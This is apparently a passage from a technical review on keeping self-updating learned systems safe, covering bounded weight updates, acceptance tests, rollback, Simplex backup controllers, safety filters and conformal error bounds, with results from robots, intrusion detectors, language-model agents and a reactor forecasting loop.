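In a closed loop, limiting how far an update can shift each decision may give little protection over many steps. Suppose the incumbent policy always takes the right action, and the limit requires the updated policy to take it with probability at least $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, at each step. The chance that the updated policy takes the right action 50 times in a row may be as low as $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. If one wrong action can cause a crash, the plant needs a much tighter limit or some other protection.

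### Updates that cannot leave a set

Training can also use a formula that makes some weights unreachable. Ariq and Shahid's test examines a finished candidate, whereas Liu and colleagues build the limit into the update itself. They work with language models that store each weight as one of 16 levels, multiplied by a scale that a block of weights shares. Many nearby values round to the same level, and an update may move a weight anywhere within that range, apart from a small safety margin. The updated weights are

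$$W = \hat W + M \odot \tanh\!\left(s\,BA^{\mathsf T}\right)$$

Here $\hat W$ is the released weights, $M$ contains each weight's distance to the nearer end of its range, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Training changes only the small matrices $A$ and $B$, while $s$ is a fixed number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, each weight stays within its range whatever the learning rate or number of steps. For example, if the levels around a weight of 0.20 are 0.10 and 0.30, the weight can move only between about 0.15 and 0.25.

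The guarantee depends on the precision of the stored numbers. Some blocks of an 8-billion-parameter model had ranges too narrow for 16-bit storage, and thousands of weights left their ranges until Liu and colleagues froze those blocks. In each of two long runs with a smaller model, one weight out of 1.4 billion still left its range. Rounding every updated weight and comparing it with the released file detects such failures.

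Behaviour can still change a lot within these ranges, which are evidently wide enough to hold both useful and badly damaged models. In one experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,000 invented facts and recalled 67% of them, but its perplexity on unrelated text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 28.7 to 42.3. In a separate pair of experiments with identical training, confining the weights to their ranges made little difference. With the limit, recall was 58.9% and perplexity was 71.0, compared with 59.3% and 74.8 without it.

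Liu and colleagues took a model that had already diverged during unrestricted training and moved each of its weights back into its range, but the model's perplexity was still about two million. They also tried to predict the change in behaviour from the size of the ranges and the model's estimated sensitivity to each weight. The prediction was too low by a factor of 16 for small movements and up to 383 for movements that used the whole range, so it can't serve as a safety limit.

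When each update starts from the previous one's weights, the room for learning shrinks, because those weights are usually closer to an end of their range. In experiments with the smaller model, each task left about 78% to 85% of the room that remained before it. At 80% per task, only 11% would remain after ten tasks. The model could almost stop learning even though every weight was still within its limits.

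Rounding the updated weights to a new set of levels restores room for further updates but creates a new released file. Liu and colleagues did this after every second task in a six-task run on the 8-billion-parameter model, and also mixed in material from earlier tasks. In both of their runs, the model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each earlier task. But over the first run, its initial recall on a new task fell from 76% to 38%, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by 13.7 points. Each new file becomes the centre of a new set of ranges, so the formula limits drift only until the next file is created. Limiting the total change over many files requires a separate comparison with the original release.

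## What protects the system after a candidate has been adopted?

An acceptance test covers only the conditions it sampled. If a quadrotor's new controller completes 300 test flights without a crash, the operator can rule out a crash rate above 1% with 95% confidence, but only for flights like those in the test. A controller that crashes once in 200 flights would pass this test about 22% of the time. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, therefore separates acceptance from release. Acceptance determines which version later updates build on, while release permits a version to operate under stated conditions and safeguards.

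### How much harm occurs before recovery

Suppose a faulty version causes harm at a rate $r$. The expected harm before the operator restores the old version is

$$E = r\,(T_\text{detect} + T_\text{rollback})$$

where $T_\text{detect}$ is the time from adoption to the alarm and $T_\text{rollback}$ is the time from the alarm until the old version is back in control.

For example, an intrusion detector faces 40 attacks a day. The old version misses 10% of them and the new one misses 25%, or six more a day. The monitor needs labels for 80 attacks handled by the new version. Those attacks take two days to occur, and their labels arrive three days later. Rollback takes a tenth of a day. The expected harm is $6 \times (5 + 0.1) = 30.6$ extra missed attacks. An instant rollback would prevent less than one of these misses, while cutting the labelling delay to one day would prevent 12.

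The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily. A quadrotor flying at 3 metres per second towards a wall one metre away has less than a third of a second for detection and rollback combined, because it also needs room to brake. Such a machine needs protection that acts within a few control steps.

### Limiting what a new version can do

The operator can first run the new version on the same inputs as the old one without letting it act, which is called shadow deployment. Alternatively, the operator can let the new version handle a small share of cases. The table applies both methods to the faulty detector.

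| Release | Days until the alarm | Extra missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic at once | 5 | 30.6 |
| A tenth of the traffic | 23 | 13.9 |
| In parallel, without acting | 5 | 0 |

Releasing the detector to a tenth of the traffic reduces the number of attacks missed during the labelling delay from 18 to 1.8. It doesn't reduce the 12 missed while the monitor collects evidence, because the monitor still needs 80 attacks handled by the new version.

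Parallel running works well for a classifier, although it also delays good updates. It is less informative for a controller, because the old controller determines which states the plant visits. A new controller that would slowly push the plant away from its target may look harmless while the old one keeps bringing the plant back.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) recommends testing an update on a fixed set of normal and difficult cases, then running it in parallel or on a small share of cases. If prediction errors or safety interventions increase, the operator should freeze learning, restore a checkpoint, narrow the operating conditions or call for human review. Restoring a checkpoint helps only if the new model caused the errors, rather than a changed environment, a broken sensor or an attack.

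Another precaution is to change versions only between episodes. The robot arm of Lou and colleagues uses one fixed version of its body model for each attempt at a task. New evidence can suspend part of that model during the attempt, but a validated replacement becomes available only afterwards. If the replacement corrects the position of a fingertip, the system also withholds any stored rule that depended on the old position until it has revalidated the rule. These restrictions prevent the arm from combining old and new estimates halfway through a movement. A quadrotor that picks up an unfamiliar payload can't wait until it lands to change versions, so it needs a safe way to switch in flight.

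### What a rollback restores

A checkpoint should contain everything the old version needs to run, including its input scaling, alarm thresholds and any error bounds calibrated for it. Restoring only the weights could leave the old model with a monitor tuned to the new one.

A rollback restores only software, so physical wear remains. If a bad controller has worn out a motor, the restored controller will run a machine that behaves differently from the one it learned to control.

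The bad version's data also remain. If the detector logged missed attacks as harmless traffic, the next candidate may learn to ignore them, and any candidate trained since the fault began may already have done so. The operator has to find and correct these records, and discard the versions that learned from them. If a backup controller saves a robot and the result is logged as the learned policy's, the next update may treat the dangerous approach as normal operation. Logs should record the action the policy proposed as well as the one the robot carried out.

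The old version may also be worse than the faulty one if the environment has changed. Suppose new attack methods raise the old detector's miss rate from 10% to 30%. Returning to it from a version that misses 25% would let two more attacks through each day. The operator can avoid this by keeping the old version running in parallel after the switch and comparing both on current traffic. A more cautious operator could flag any connection that either version flags. The system would then catch every attack the old version catches, but analysts would have to handle both versions' false alarms.

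### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex, unverified controller with a simple, trusted one. A monitor lets the complex controller act until the plant approaches a state from which the simple one might be unable to recover. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed the architecture for testing new controllers and updating control systems while they run.

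This suits self-updating policies because the safety argument depends on the backup, the monitor and the plant, so it holds however the policy changes, even if an update makes the policy useless. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than verifying the controller.

The central calculation is of the backup's region of attraction, the set of states from which it can bring the plant back. Overestimating this region is unsafe, and underestimating it makes the backup intervene needlessly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) calculates such regions for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. The calculation took about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop. During operation, the monitor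 predicts the robot's state a few steps ahead and switches to the backup if that state lies outside the safe part of the region for the current curve. Each check takes 0.03 milliseconds on average, out of a 50-millisecond control period.

They first simulated the robot with the same equations used to calculate the regions. In each of 4,000 runs, they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. Looking one step ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. They then added wheel slip and sensor noise to the simulation, and finally tried a real robot:

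| Look-ahead | Worst deviation in simulation with slip | Worst deviation on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The real trials included sharper curves and switching between two backups, so the two columns aren't exactly comparable. With ten steps of look-ahead, the real robot broke the limit only when it could use both backups, and the violations occurred when it switched directly to the faster one during a recovery. A longer look-ahead makes the backup take over earlier, which leaves room for effects missing from the equations. But the 15-step margin comes from trials with only 4 to 11 interventions per setting, not from the proof, and it might be too small on icy pavement.

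Jäger and colleagues also used the system, with a look-ahead of 12 steps, to protect a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. Over three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. The backup took over about once per run, for at most about a second.

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) uses a buffer zone to allow for delays. The backup takes over when the plant reaches a set fraction of the safety limit, and returns control once the plant is back inside that boundary. With a limit of one metre and a fraction of 0.8, the backup is triggered at 0.8 metres. If it takes a tenth of a second to respond, a robot drifting outwards at one metre per second reaches 0.9 metres, which leaves 0.1 metres to turn it around.

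The learner in that system also trains on examples of the backup successfully rescuing the plant, and it draws more of these examples when the plant is closer to danger. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) likewise uses the backup to correct the learner, and aims to keep the plant safe even if learning never succeeds.

A backup protects the plant only in conditions where it has been shown to work. Mao and colleagues warn that a fixed backup may not be as safe as assumed when the real plant differs greatly from its model. Their backup updates its physical model to match current conditions. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) describes a similar design for walking robots on changing ground. Updating the model extends the range of conditions the backup can handle, but the backup's safety then depends on the updated model being accurate enough.

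### Correcting individual actions

A safety filter changes the policy's proposed action only as much as a safety condition requires. Suppose a quadrotor is a distance $h$ from a wall and flies towards it at a commanded speed $u$, while wind adds an unknown speed $d$ in the same direction. The distance then changes at the rate $h' = -(u+d)$. A control barrier function is a quantity that stays positive while the system is safe, and here $h$ itself will do. The filter requires

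$$h' \ge -\gamma h$$

for some positive $\gamma$, so the quadrotor has to slow down as it approaches and never reaches the wall.

If the adapting model estimates the wind at $\hat d$ with an error of at most $D$, the filter has to allow for the worst case:

$$u \le \gamma h - \hat d - D$$

The highest permitted speed is 0.35 metres per second when the quadrotor is half a metre from the wall, $\gamma = 1$ per second, the estimated wind is 0.1 metres per second and the error bound $D$ is 0.05. The filter leaves a command of 0.3 unchanged and reduces a command of 0.6 to 0.35. If an update makes the model worse and $D$ rises to 0.3, the permitted speed falls to 0.1. A bad update therefore slows the quadrotor instead of making it crash, provided the error bound is correct and the motors can deliver the required motion.

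Jäger and colleagues list two practical drawbacks of the filter. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can switch its correction on and off rapidly, which produces jerky commands and wears out the motors. For many nonlinear plants, the filter must also solve a difficult optimisation problem at every step and may not finish in time.

### Error bounds for a model that keeps changing

Conformal prediction derives an error bound from a model's past errors. The standard version assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which is false when both the model and the wind are changing. The online version corrects its bound $q$ after each new error $S$:

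$$q \leftarrow q + \eta\,(\mathbf{1}[S > q] - \alpha)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[S>q]$ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. With a target miss rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, each miss raises the bound by $0.9\eta$ and each success lowers it by $0.1\eta$, so the bound holds steady when one error in ten exceeds it. The long-run miss rate approaches $\alpha$ for any sequence of errors that stays within some fixed limit.

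*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) adapts this rule to a controller that plans ten steps, or half a second, ahead. The controller can't measure the model's error directly, because that would require measuring the state's rate of change. Instead, the method compares how far the state moved with how far the model predicted it would move, and takes the largest discrepancy over any part of the last half second. Each ten-step prediction can be scored only after its half second has passed, so the method keeps ten separate bounds and staggers their updates, one per step.

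The controller needs a limit on the model's error at every moment, but $q$ limits only the accumulated discrepancy. To convert one into the other, the method assumes a known limit $L$ on how fast the error can change. A large error then can't vanish at once, so it must leave a noticeable discrepancy. If $q$ is small enough for an error to rise and fade within the half second, the error never exceeds

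$$\sqrt{2Lq}$$

With $L = 4$ and $q = 0.02$, this is 0.4 metres per second squared. For larger values of $q$, a different formula applies.

The theorem states that, in the long run, the plant stays safe throughout at least 90% of the ten-step predictions. Besides the limit $L$, it assumes that the model's parameters stay bounded and that the controller can always find a safe action for the current error bound. A single flight may be too short for the long-run average to be informative, because after $K$ updates of one bound, the theorem still allows the miss rate to differ from its target by more than $1/K$. In a five-second flight, each of the ten bounds is updated at most ten times, so the permitted difference is more than ten percentage points.

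Cherenson and Panagou tested the method on a simulated quadcopter flying through a narrow gap in changing wind, with every layer of its neural network adapting. The bound covered the true error 98.77% of the time, against a target of 90%, and the quadcopter got through. With an established disturbance estimator instead, the bound covered the error 50% of the time and the quadcopter hit an obstacle. When they switched off adaptation but kept the conformal bound, coverage was 94.0%. The frozen model was less accurate, but the bound was wide enough to stop the quadcopter from risking the gap.

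### Neural barriers on a real quadrotor

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) combines a safety filter with a neural model that learns during flight. The filter corrects commands 100 times a second, while the system updates the bound on the model's error ten times a second and the model itself about twice a second. Each time the system adopts a new model, it discards the data used to compute the bound and starts collecting again. The bound therefore reflects the new model's errors on data it didn't train on, but just after each model update it is based on very few measurements.

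In the real experiments, a 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight through a wind of 7.6 metres per second. It had to stay at least one metre from the centres of two obstacles. The table gives averages over five trials.

| Filter | Time spent inside the limit | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, without adaptation | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive with a simple linear model (two versions) | about 53% | 0.06 m |
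| Neural, learning starts after 4 seconds of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural, learning starts after 20 seconds of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural, trained before the flight (two versions) | 0.41% and 1.38% | 0.14 m and 0.12 m |

The neural filters were far safer than the linear adaptive ones, but the filter without adaptation was the safest. Adaptation let the quadrotor fly closer to the obstacles, which matters only if the task requires flying that close. At worst, the early-starting neural filter came about 12 centimetres too close, compared with 6 to 7 for the linear filters.

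Pan and colleagues set the error bound to hold with 90% probability in these flights. They approximated the model's error from successive measurements of the quadrotor's motion. A stricter version of the bound avoids that approximation but requires known limits on how sharply the model and the true disturbance can vary. In simulations with a changing disturbance and one obstacle, the robot avoided the obstacle with both versions, staying an average of 2.62 metres away with the stricter version and 0.36 metres away with the approximate one.

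### When an update weakens the safeguards

A new version can make the safeguards around it less reliable. Wang and colleagues note that a new model of the plant can invalidate the error margins used by a safety filter, while a change to sensors or software can invalidate its timing. A failure detector that reads a network's internal features may stop working when training changes those features. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the policy, monitor and backup together whenever any of them changes, and checking how quickly they respond and whether recovery is still possible.

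Safeguards can also fail together. If the policy and the filter use the same camera, a dirty lens may hide an obstacle from both. A backup with its own distance sensor might still detect the obstacle and stop the system.

An effective safety filter can hide the fact that a policy is getting worse, because the robot keeps completing its tasks while the filter corrects more and more of its actions. The operator should treat a rising number of corrections as a warning. Raising the alarm threshold to reduce interruptions would remove that warning without making the policy safer.

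Physical risk adds up over repeated updates, as does the risk of false adoptions. If each round has at most a 0.1% chance of a safety violation, the chance of a violation over 500 rounds is only guaranteed to be at most 50%. Zhou and colleagues also count the risk from rejected trials, recoveries and resets, so even an update that is never adopted can use up part of the risk the operator is willing to accept.

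## Do acceptance tests help in practice?

An acceptance test blocks some harmful updates, but it also rejects or delays some useful ones. Experiments published in 2026 measured both effects in intrusion detectors, engineering models and language-model agents. In some experiments the test prevented a serious decline, while in others the system did better with a looser test or none.

### Missed gains and prevented losses

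Suppose a share $\pi$ of all candidates are improvements with an average gain of $G$, and the rest cause an average loss of $L$. The test passes a share $\alpha$ of the improvements and a share $\beta$ of the harmful candidates. As Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, point out, updating then raises performance on average only if the accepted gains exceed the accepted losses:

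$$\pi\alpha G > (1-\pi)\beta L$$

This condition compares tested updating with never updating. An operator could also adopt every candidate, and the test beats that option only if the losses it prevents exceed the gains it misses:

$$(1-\pi)(1-\beta)L > \pi(1-\alpha)G$$

For example, suppose 80% of candidates gain one point each, and the test passes 40% of these good candidates and 2% of the bad ones. The table shows the average change per candidate.

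| Loss from a bad update | Adopt everything | Use the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.60 | +0.32 |
| 2.4 | +0.32 | +0.31 |
| 4 | 0 | +0.30 |
| 10 | −1.20 | +0.28 |

Using the test is better than adopting every candidate update only if a bad update loses more than about 2.4 points. The size of that loss hardly affects the outcome with the test, because so few bad candidates pass. The test's main drawback is that it misses 0.48 points of gains. The calculation leaves out labeling costs, the effects of delay, and the chance that a later candidate makes up for a missed gain.

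### One test, two results

Cheng and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off with a language model that repairs faulty programs. Updates changed only a stored 360-character instruction, called a skill, and not the model's weights. In each of 12 rounds, the agent attempted tasks from one family, such as errors at the boundaries of a range, and then proposed a new skill. They measured the effect on hidden tasks from all nine families.

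The agent was run in two arrangements, with a single skill for every task or a separate skill for each task family. For each arrangement, the table gives the average hidden score over 27 runs and the number of adopted updates that lowered the next hidden score.

| Rule | Shared skill: score | Harmful updates | Separate skills: score | Harmful updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.793 | none | 0.793 | none |
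| Adopt every usable proposal | 0.696 | 168 of 324 | 0.871 | 24 of 321 |
| Loose test on average scores | 0.744 | 71 of 151 | 0.884 | 11 of 287 |
| Strict test | 0.785 | 6 of 12 | 0.848 | 0 of 63 |

With a shared skill, about half of the proposals did harm when adopted. The strict test prevented most of the damage, but the agent still did no better than one that never updated. With separate skills, only 7% of proposals did harm, and the agent scored lower with the strict test than with the loose one because the strict test blocked so many useful updates. It also scored lower with the strict test than when it adopted every proposal, though that difference is less certain.

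Limiting where each update applied therefore helped more than any of the tests. The strict test could not replace this limit, because it checked only families the agent had already met. In eight separate runs with a shared skill, the agent adopted one update per run under the strict test. All eight updates were safe on hidden tests from their own family, but six lowered the score across all families.

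The separate skills worked this well partly because the system was given each task's family. When a trained classifier chose the skill instead, the average score under the strict test fell from 0.848 to 0.810. The results also depend on how much the model has left to learn. A stronger model started at 0.909 and adopted only two updates in 27 runs with separate skills, and those updates made no clear difference to its score.

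### When tests share their mistakes

A second acceptance test helps only if it rejects harmful candidates that the first one passes. If each test passes 10% of harmful candidates and the tests' errors are independent, only 1% pass both. If both tests pass the same harmful candidates, 10% still get through despite the extra testing.

Cheng and colleagues checked for this overlap in 479 comparisons between a current and a proposed skill. A test on public examples, which the agent could see while it worked, passed 209 proposals that were not real improvements, 197 of them harmful. Another test, which used private examples and checked whether a program's output changed as it should when its input changed, passed only 12 such proposals, three of them harmful.

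Requiring a proposal to pass both tests changed none of the decisions, so all 12 remaining mistakes must have passed the public test too. The correlation between the two tests' errors was only 0.16, which suggests that combining them would help, but a correlation can be low simply because one test makes far more errors than the other. It is more useful to check whether a new test catches any of the bad candidates that the existing test accepts. In the 27 full runs with separate skills, using only private examples and a basic program-safety check led to the same 324 decisions as the complete strict test.

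### Candidates with a handicap

An experiment that puts candidates at a disadvantage can also make a test look more valuable than it is. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found this problem in their earlier experiments with intrusion detectors. They used three public datasets, CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT, and simulated traffic that changed gradually from one kind to another.

The incumbent had trained on 2,000 benign and 2,000 attack connections, but the candidates had only 512 of each. Candidates also had to use the incumbent's preprocessing, which scales and compresses inputs using parameters fitted to the original training data. The table shows how many points of balanced accuracy the detector gained or lost by adopting every candidate, compared with never updating.

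| Traffic | Candidate's preprocessing | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing | Incumbent's | +6.31 | +1.39 | −4.95 |
| Changing | Its own | +7.21 | +2.55 | +1.03 |
| Unchanged | Incumbent's | −4.09 | −0.68 | −5.87 |
| Unchanged | Its own | −1.74 | −0.65 | −0.38 |

When candidate models reused the incumbent's preprocessing, updates appeared to do serious harm on ToN-IoT, even though the traffic had changed. An acceptance test with 32 labelled connections seemed to help a lot, scoring 5.56 points above adopting every update. When each candidate fitted its own preprocessing, adopting every update helped on all three datasets, and the test added only 0.64 points on ToN-IoT.

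The remaining losses in unchanged traffic came from the candidates' smaller training sets. When candidates also had 2,000 examples per class, the average effect of updating was +0.19, −0.02 and −0.01 points. This is roughly to be expected, because these candidates were trained in the same way as the incumbent, on the same kind of traffic.

The comparison is more informative when traffic changes. Raising the number of examples from 512 to 2,000 per class then added 0.53 points on CICIDS2017, 1.67 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.38 on ToN-IoT. The ToN-IoT gain is below the half point that Fernández-Barrios and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest effect that matters. An earlier version of the experiment gave gains of 0.82, 1.66 and 1.00, but identical connections could appear in both its training and evaluation data. The improvement came mostly from fewer false alarms, but the detectors still flagged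 about 28% of benign connections on two of the datasets, far too many for real use.

When candidates were well trained, the 32-label test had little to correct and gave no clear average benefit in either changing or unchanged traffic. A stricter version that rejected ties lowered performance by 0.34 points on UNSW-NB15. But when candidates were trained on only 512 examples per class and traffic was unchanged, the stricter version improved performance by 0.34 to 1.68 points. Testing may still provide protection with fewer labels, because raising the training set to 2,000 examples per class takes 2,976 more labels for each candidate.

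### Nine policies compared

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues then tested nine update policies on the same traffic and candidates, with 2,000 examples per class. The table shows each policy's gain over never updating when the traffic changed.

| Policy | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt every candidate | +9.44 | +4.06 | +2.50 |
| Test on 32 labels, accept ties | +9.53 | +4.05 | +2.70 |
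| Test on 32 labels, reject ties | +9.28 | +3.83 | +2.28 |
| Estimate accuracy from the models' confidence (ATC) | +8.80 | +3.84 | +2.60 |
| Estimate accuracy from the models' confidence (DoC) | +6.85 | +3.47 | +2.71 |
| Combine several models' predictions | +9.35 | +3.64 | +2.26 |
| Retrain on half old and half new data | +8.55 | +1.99 | +1.28 |
| Retrain when errors rise (DDM) | +8.66 | +1.39 | +0.69 |
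| Retrain when errors rise (ADWIN) | +0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No policy was best on all three datasets. Mixing in old data, which beat tested updating in Ma and Wu's simulation, did worse here than adopting every candidate. A likely reason is that their robot still had to perform its old tasks, while the detector's old traffic gradually disappeared. The two error monitors ran with default settings, and ADWIN rarely triggered an update, so better settings might improve them.

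The ranking also depended on the candidates. With 512 examples per class and unchanged traffic, all the alternatives that needed no new labels did better than adopting every candidate. With 2,000 examples, most of that advantage disappeared. When the comparison was repeated with duplicate connections kept apart, several differences became less certain, and again no approach was best overall.

### Thirteen replays of recorded traffic

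The simulations mixed traffic artificially, so Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also replayed recorded traffic in its original order. Adopting every candidate did at least as well as never updating in all 13 replays. The table covers the seven replays in the final set. The sequential test in the last column limits the chance of ever making a false adoption.

| Replay | Incumbent's balanced accuracy | Adopt everything | 32-label test | Sequential test |
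|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, Tuesday to the next three days | 59.0% | +14.78 | +11.52 | +0.16 |
| CICIDS2017, Wednesday to Friday | 51.8% | +35.29 | +27.64 | +0.91 |
| CICIDS2017, Thursday to Friday | 49.0% | +36.07 | +27.71 | +1.56 |
| CICIDS2017, within Wednesday | 84.7% | +6.47 | +6.02 | +0.56 |
| CICIDS2017, within Thursday | 48.3% | +0.88 | +0.88 | 0.00 |
| UNSW-NB15, first 20% used for training | 82.9% | +8.35 | +9.90 | +10.76 |
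| UNSW-NB15, first 40% used for training | 84.2% | +7.64 | +8.38 | +6.92 |

In the first three replays, new kinds of attack had left the incumbent little better than guessing. Almost any retrained model would have improved on it, and the 32-label test lost more than a fifth of the available gain. The sequential test adopted at most one update per run and lost nearly all of the gain. On UNSW-NB15, where the incumbent still worked fairly well, the 32-label test did slightly better than adopting every update.

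These results suggest using a stricter test while the incumbent is performing well and a looser one after it has clearly failed. Records of 250 alarms from the earlier simulations also support this. The worse the incumbent had performed just before an alarm, the more the candidate improved on it afterwards, with a correlation of about −0.7. The strength of the alarm had almost no relation to the improvement. However, those simulations used the handicapped candidates, and nobody has yet tested a policy that adjusts its strictness in this way.

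The replays also don't show how often updating does harm during deployment. The seven in the table come from only two datasets. ToN-IoT, the dataset on which updating had looked most harmful, has no timestamps, so it couldn't be replayed in order.

### Forecasts for a reactor test loop

*Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal–Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) combines an acceptance test with advice from language models. The system forecasts conditions in an experimental loop that contains the main components of a pressurised-water reactor. A neural network uses the last 60 seconds of measurements to predict 77 temperatures, pressures and flow rates for the next 10 seconds.

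The current model makes the forecasts while candidates train in the background, some of them using a different type of network. A candidate replaces the current model only if it lowers the average error by at least 0.02 without getting worse on five other measures, including the size of its largest errors. Five language-model agents diagnose problems, suggest which type of network to train and can veto a replacement, but they can't approve a candidate that fails the test.

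Lim and colleagues ran the system on two recordings of conditions missing from the original training data, with three random seeds for each.

| Method | Average error | Time above the warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 7.06 | 56.8% |
| Scheduled background training | 6.96 | 54.1% |
| Fixed rules for when to retrain | 6.54 | 46.4% |
| Agents review every step | 5.72 | 35.8% |

Over the six runs with full agent review, the system replaced its model 13 times. In one run, it moved from the original network to a transformer and later to a network that represents links between measurements. The final models also had a lower average error on the original training data (1.96 compared with 2.91), so adapting to new conditions had not reduced accuracy on that data.

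The improvement over the frozen model is fairly clear, but six runs are too few to rank the adaptive methods. Every adaptive method used the same acceptance test, so the experiment can't show what the test contributed. The average error also combines temperatures, pressures and flow rates in their own units, so measurements with large numerical values can dominate it.

### A 3D printer that waits for evidence

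*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated metal printer that builds a part in layers by melting material with a laser. A neural network predicts the temperature and depth of the molten pool over the next 50 steps, and a controller uses the predictions to set the laser's power.

After an alarm, the system collects 300 measurements and trains a small add-on to a copy of the network. It then compares the copy with the original on 50 new measurements and adopts the copy if its average error is significantly lower at the 5% level. If the copy fails this test, training continues with more data. After three failures in a row, the system can stop and flag the problem for a person to investigate.

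The test may be less reliable than its 5% level suggests. It accounts for correlated errors by resampling measurements in blocks of three, but each measurement is based on a 50-step forecast, so neighbouring forecasts share nearly all their steps. A worthless update also has up to a 15% chance of passing at least once in three attempts at the 5% level.

Chen and colleagues simulated metal printing with limits on the depth of the pool, and changed the metal's properties partway through a print. The pool's depth exceeded its upper limit 46% of the time with a frozen model, 18% with a model that updated at every step, and 15.5% with tested updates. They report one print per method, so the difference between 18% and 15.5% is weak evidence for the test. All three rates are well above the 5% the controller was designed to allow. Every update passed its test in the printing experiments, so the experiments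 never triggered the call for human help.

A simpler simulated system, run 30 times per method, shows more clearly how testing delays updates. In one run, the system changed at step 200 and the alarm came at step 207, but the controller kept using the outdated model until a new one replaced it at step 356. Because of such delays, some methods that updated at every step without a test had lower tracking errors and fewer violations over the whole run.

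In the same simulations, the test made little difference when the system trained only the small add-on. When the system retrained the whole network, the untested version was much less consistent than the tested one and in some cases broke its limits often. A test is therefore more useful when the training method is more likely to produce a bad candidate.

### From recordings to live use

Recorded data doesn't change in response to the model under test. This matters little for Lim and colleagues' forecasts, because the forecasts don't control the loop. The 13 replays omit two effects that an intrusion detector can have in service: attackers may change tactics once it starts to block them, and its alarms may determine which connections analysts label.

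A replay would also have missed most of the damage to Luo and colleagues' self-trained language models, because that damage came from updates that changed the text the models learned from next. Simulations can include such feedback, but only as their designers model it. Chen and colleagues' printer simulation includes heat conduction but not the flow of molten metal.

### Products that retrain on live feedback

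Companies with self-updating products could provide better evidence, but they publish little about how they decide to adopt an update. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes one such product from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Tab is a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on whether users accept the suggestions. In the company's example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for making no suggestion, so a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

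The training method needs data from the version in use, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step takes one and a half to two hours. An acceptance test that took a day would therefore slow learning as well as adoption.

Cursor reports that its new default model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same number of requests, this means about 1% more accepted suggestions and far fewer rejected ones. The company doesn't describe a test that each intermediate version must pass. Frequent adoption may be reasonable here, because a poor suggestion usually delays the user only briefly and the next version arrives within hours. But the acceptance rate doesn't count errors that programmers notice only after accepting the code.

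Google has been more explicit about its acceptance test. In *TFX* (2017), Baylor, Breck and colleagues describe a platform that Google uses to continuously retrain models for the Google Play app store as new data arrive. The platform checks that a new model runs without errors, then compares its quality with a fixed threshold and with a baseline such as the model in use. If the new model fails, the platform keeps it out of service and alerts the team. Google reports that app installations rose 2% after it adopted the platform, but it credits better analysis of data and models in general, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the test alone.

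Neither company reports how many candidates it rejected or how well they would have performed. For a classifier, an operator can measure that performance by running some of the rejected candidates in parallel. This doesn't work for Tab, because nobody can observe whether a user would have accepted a suggestion that never appeared. Cursor would have to show some users the rejected version's suggestions to measure any improvement it missed by rejecting that version.
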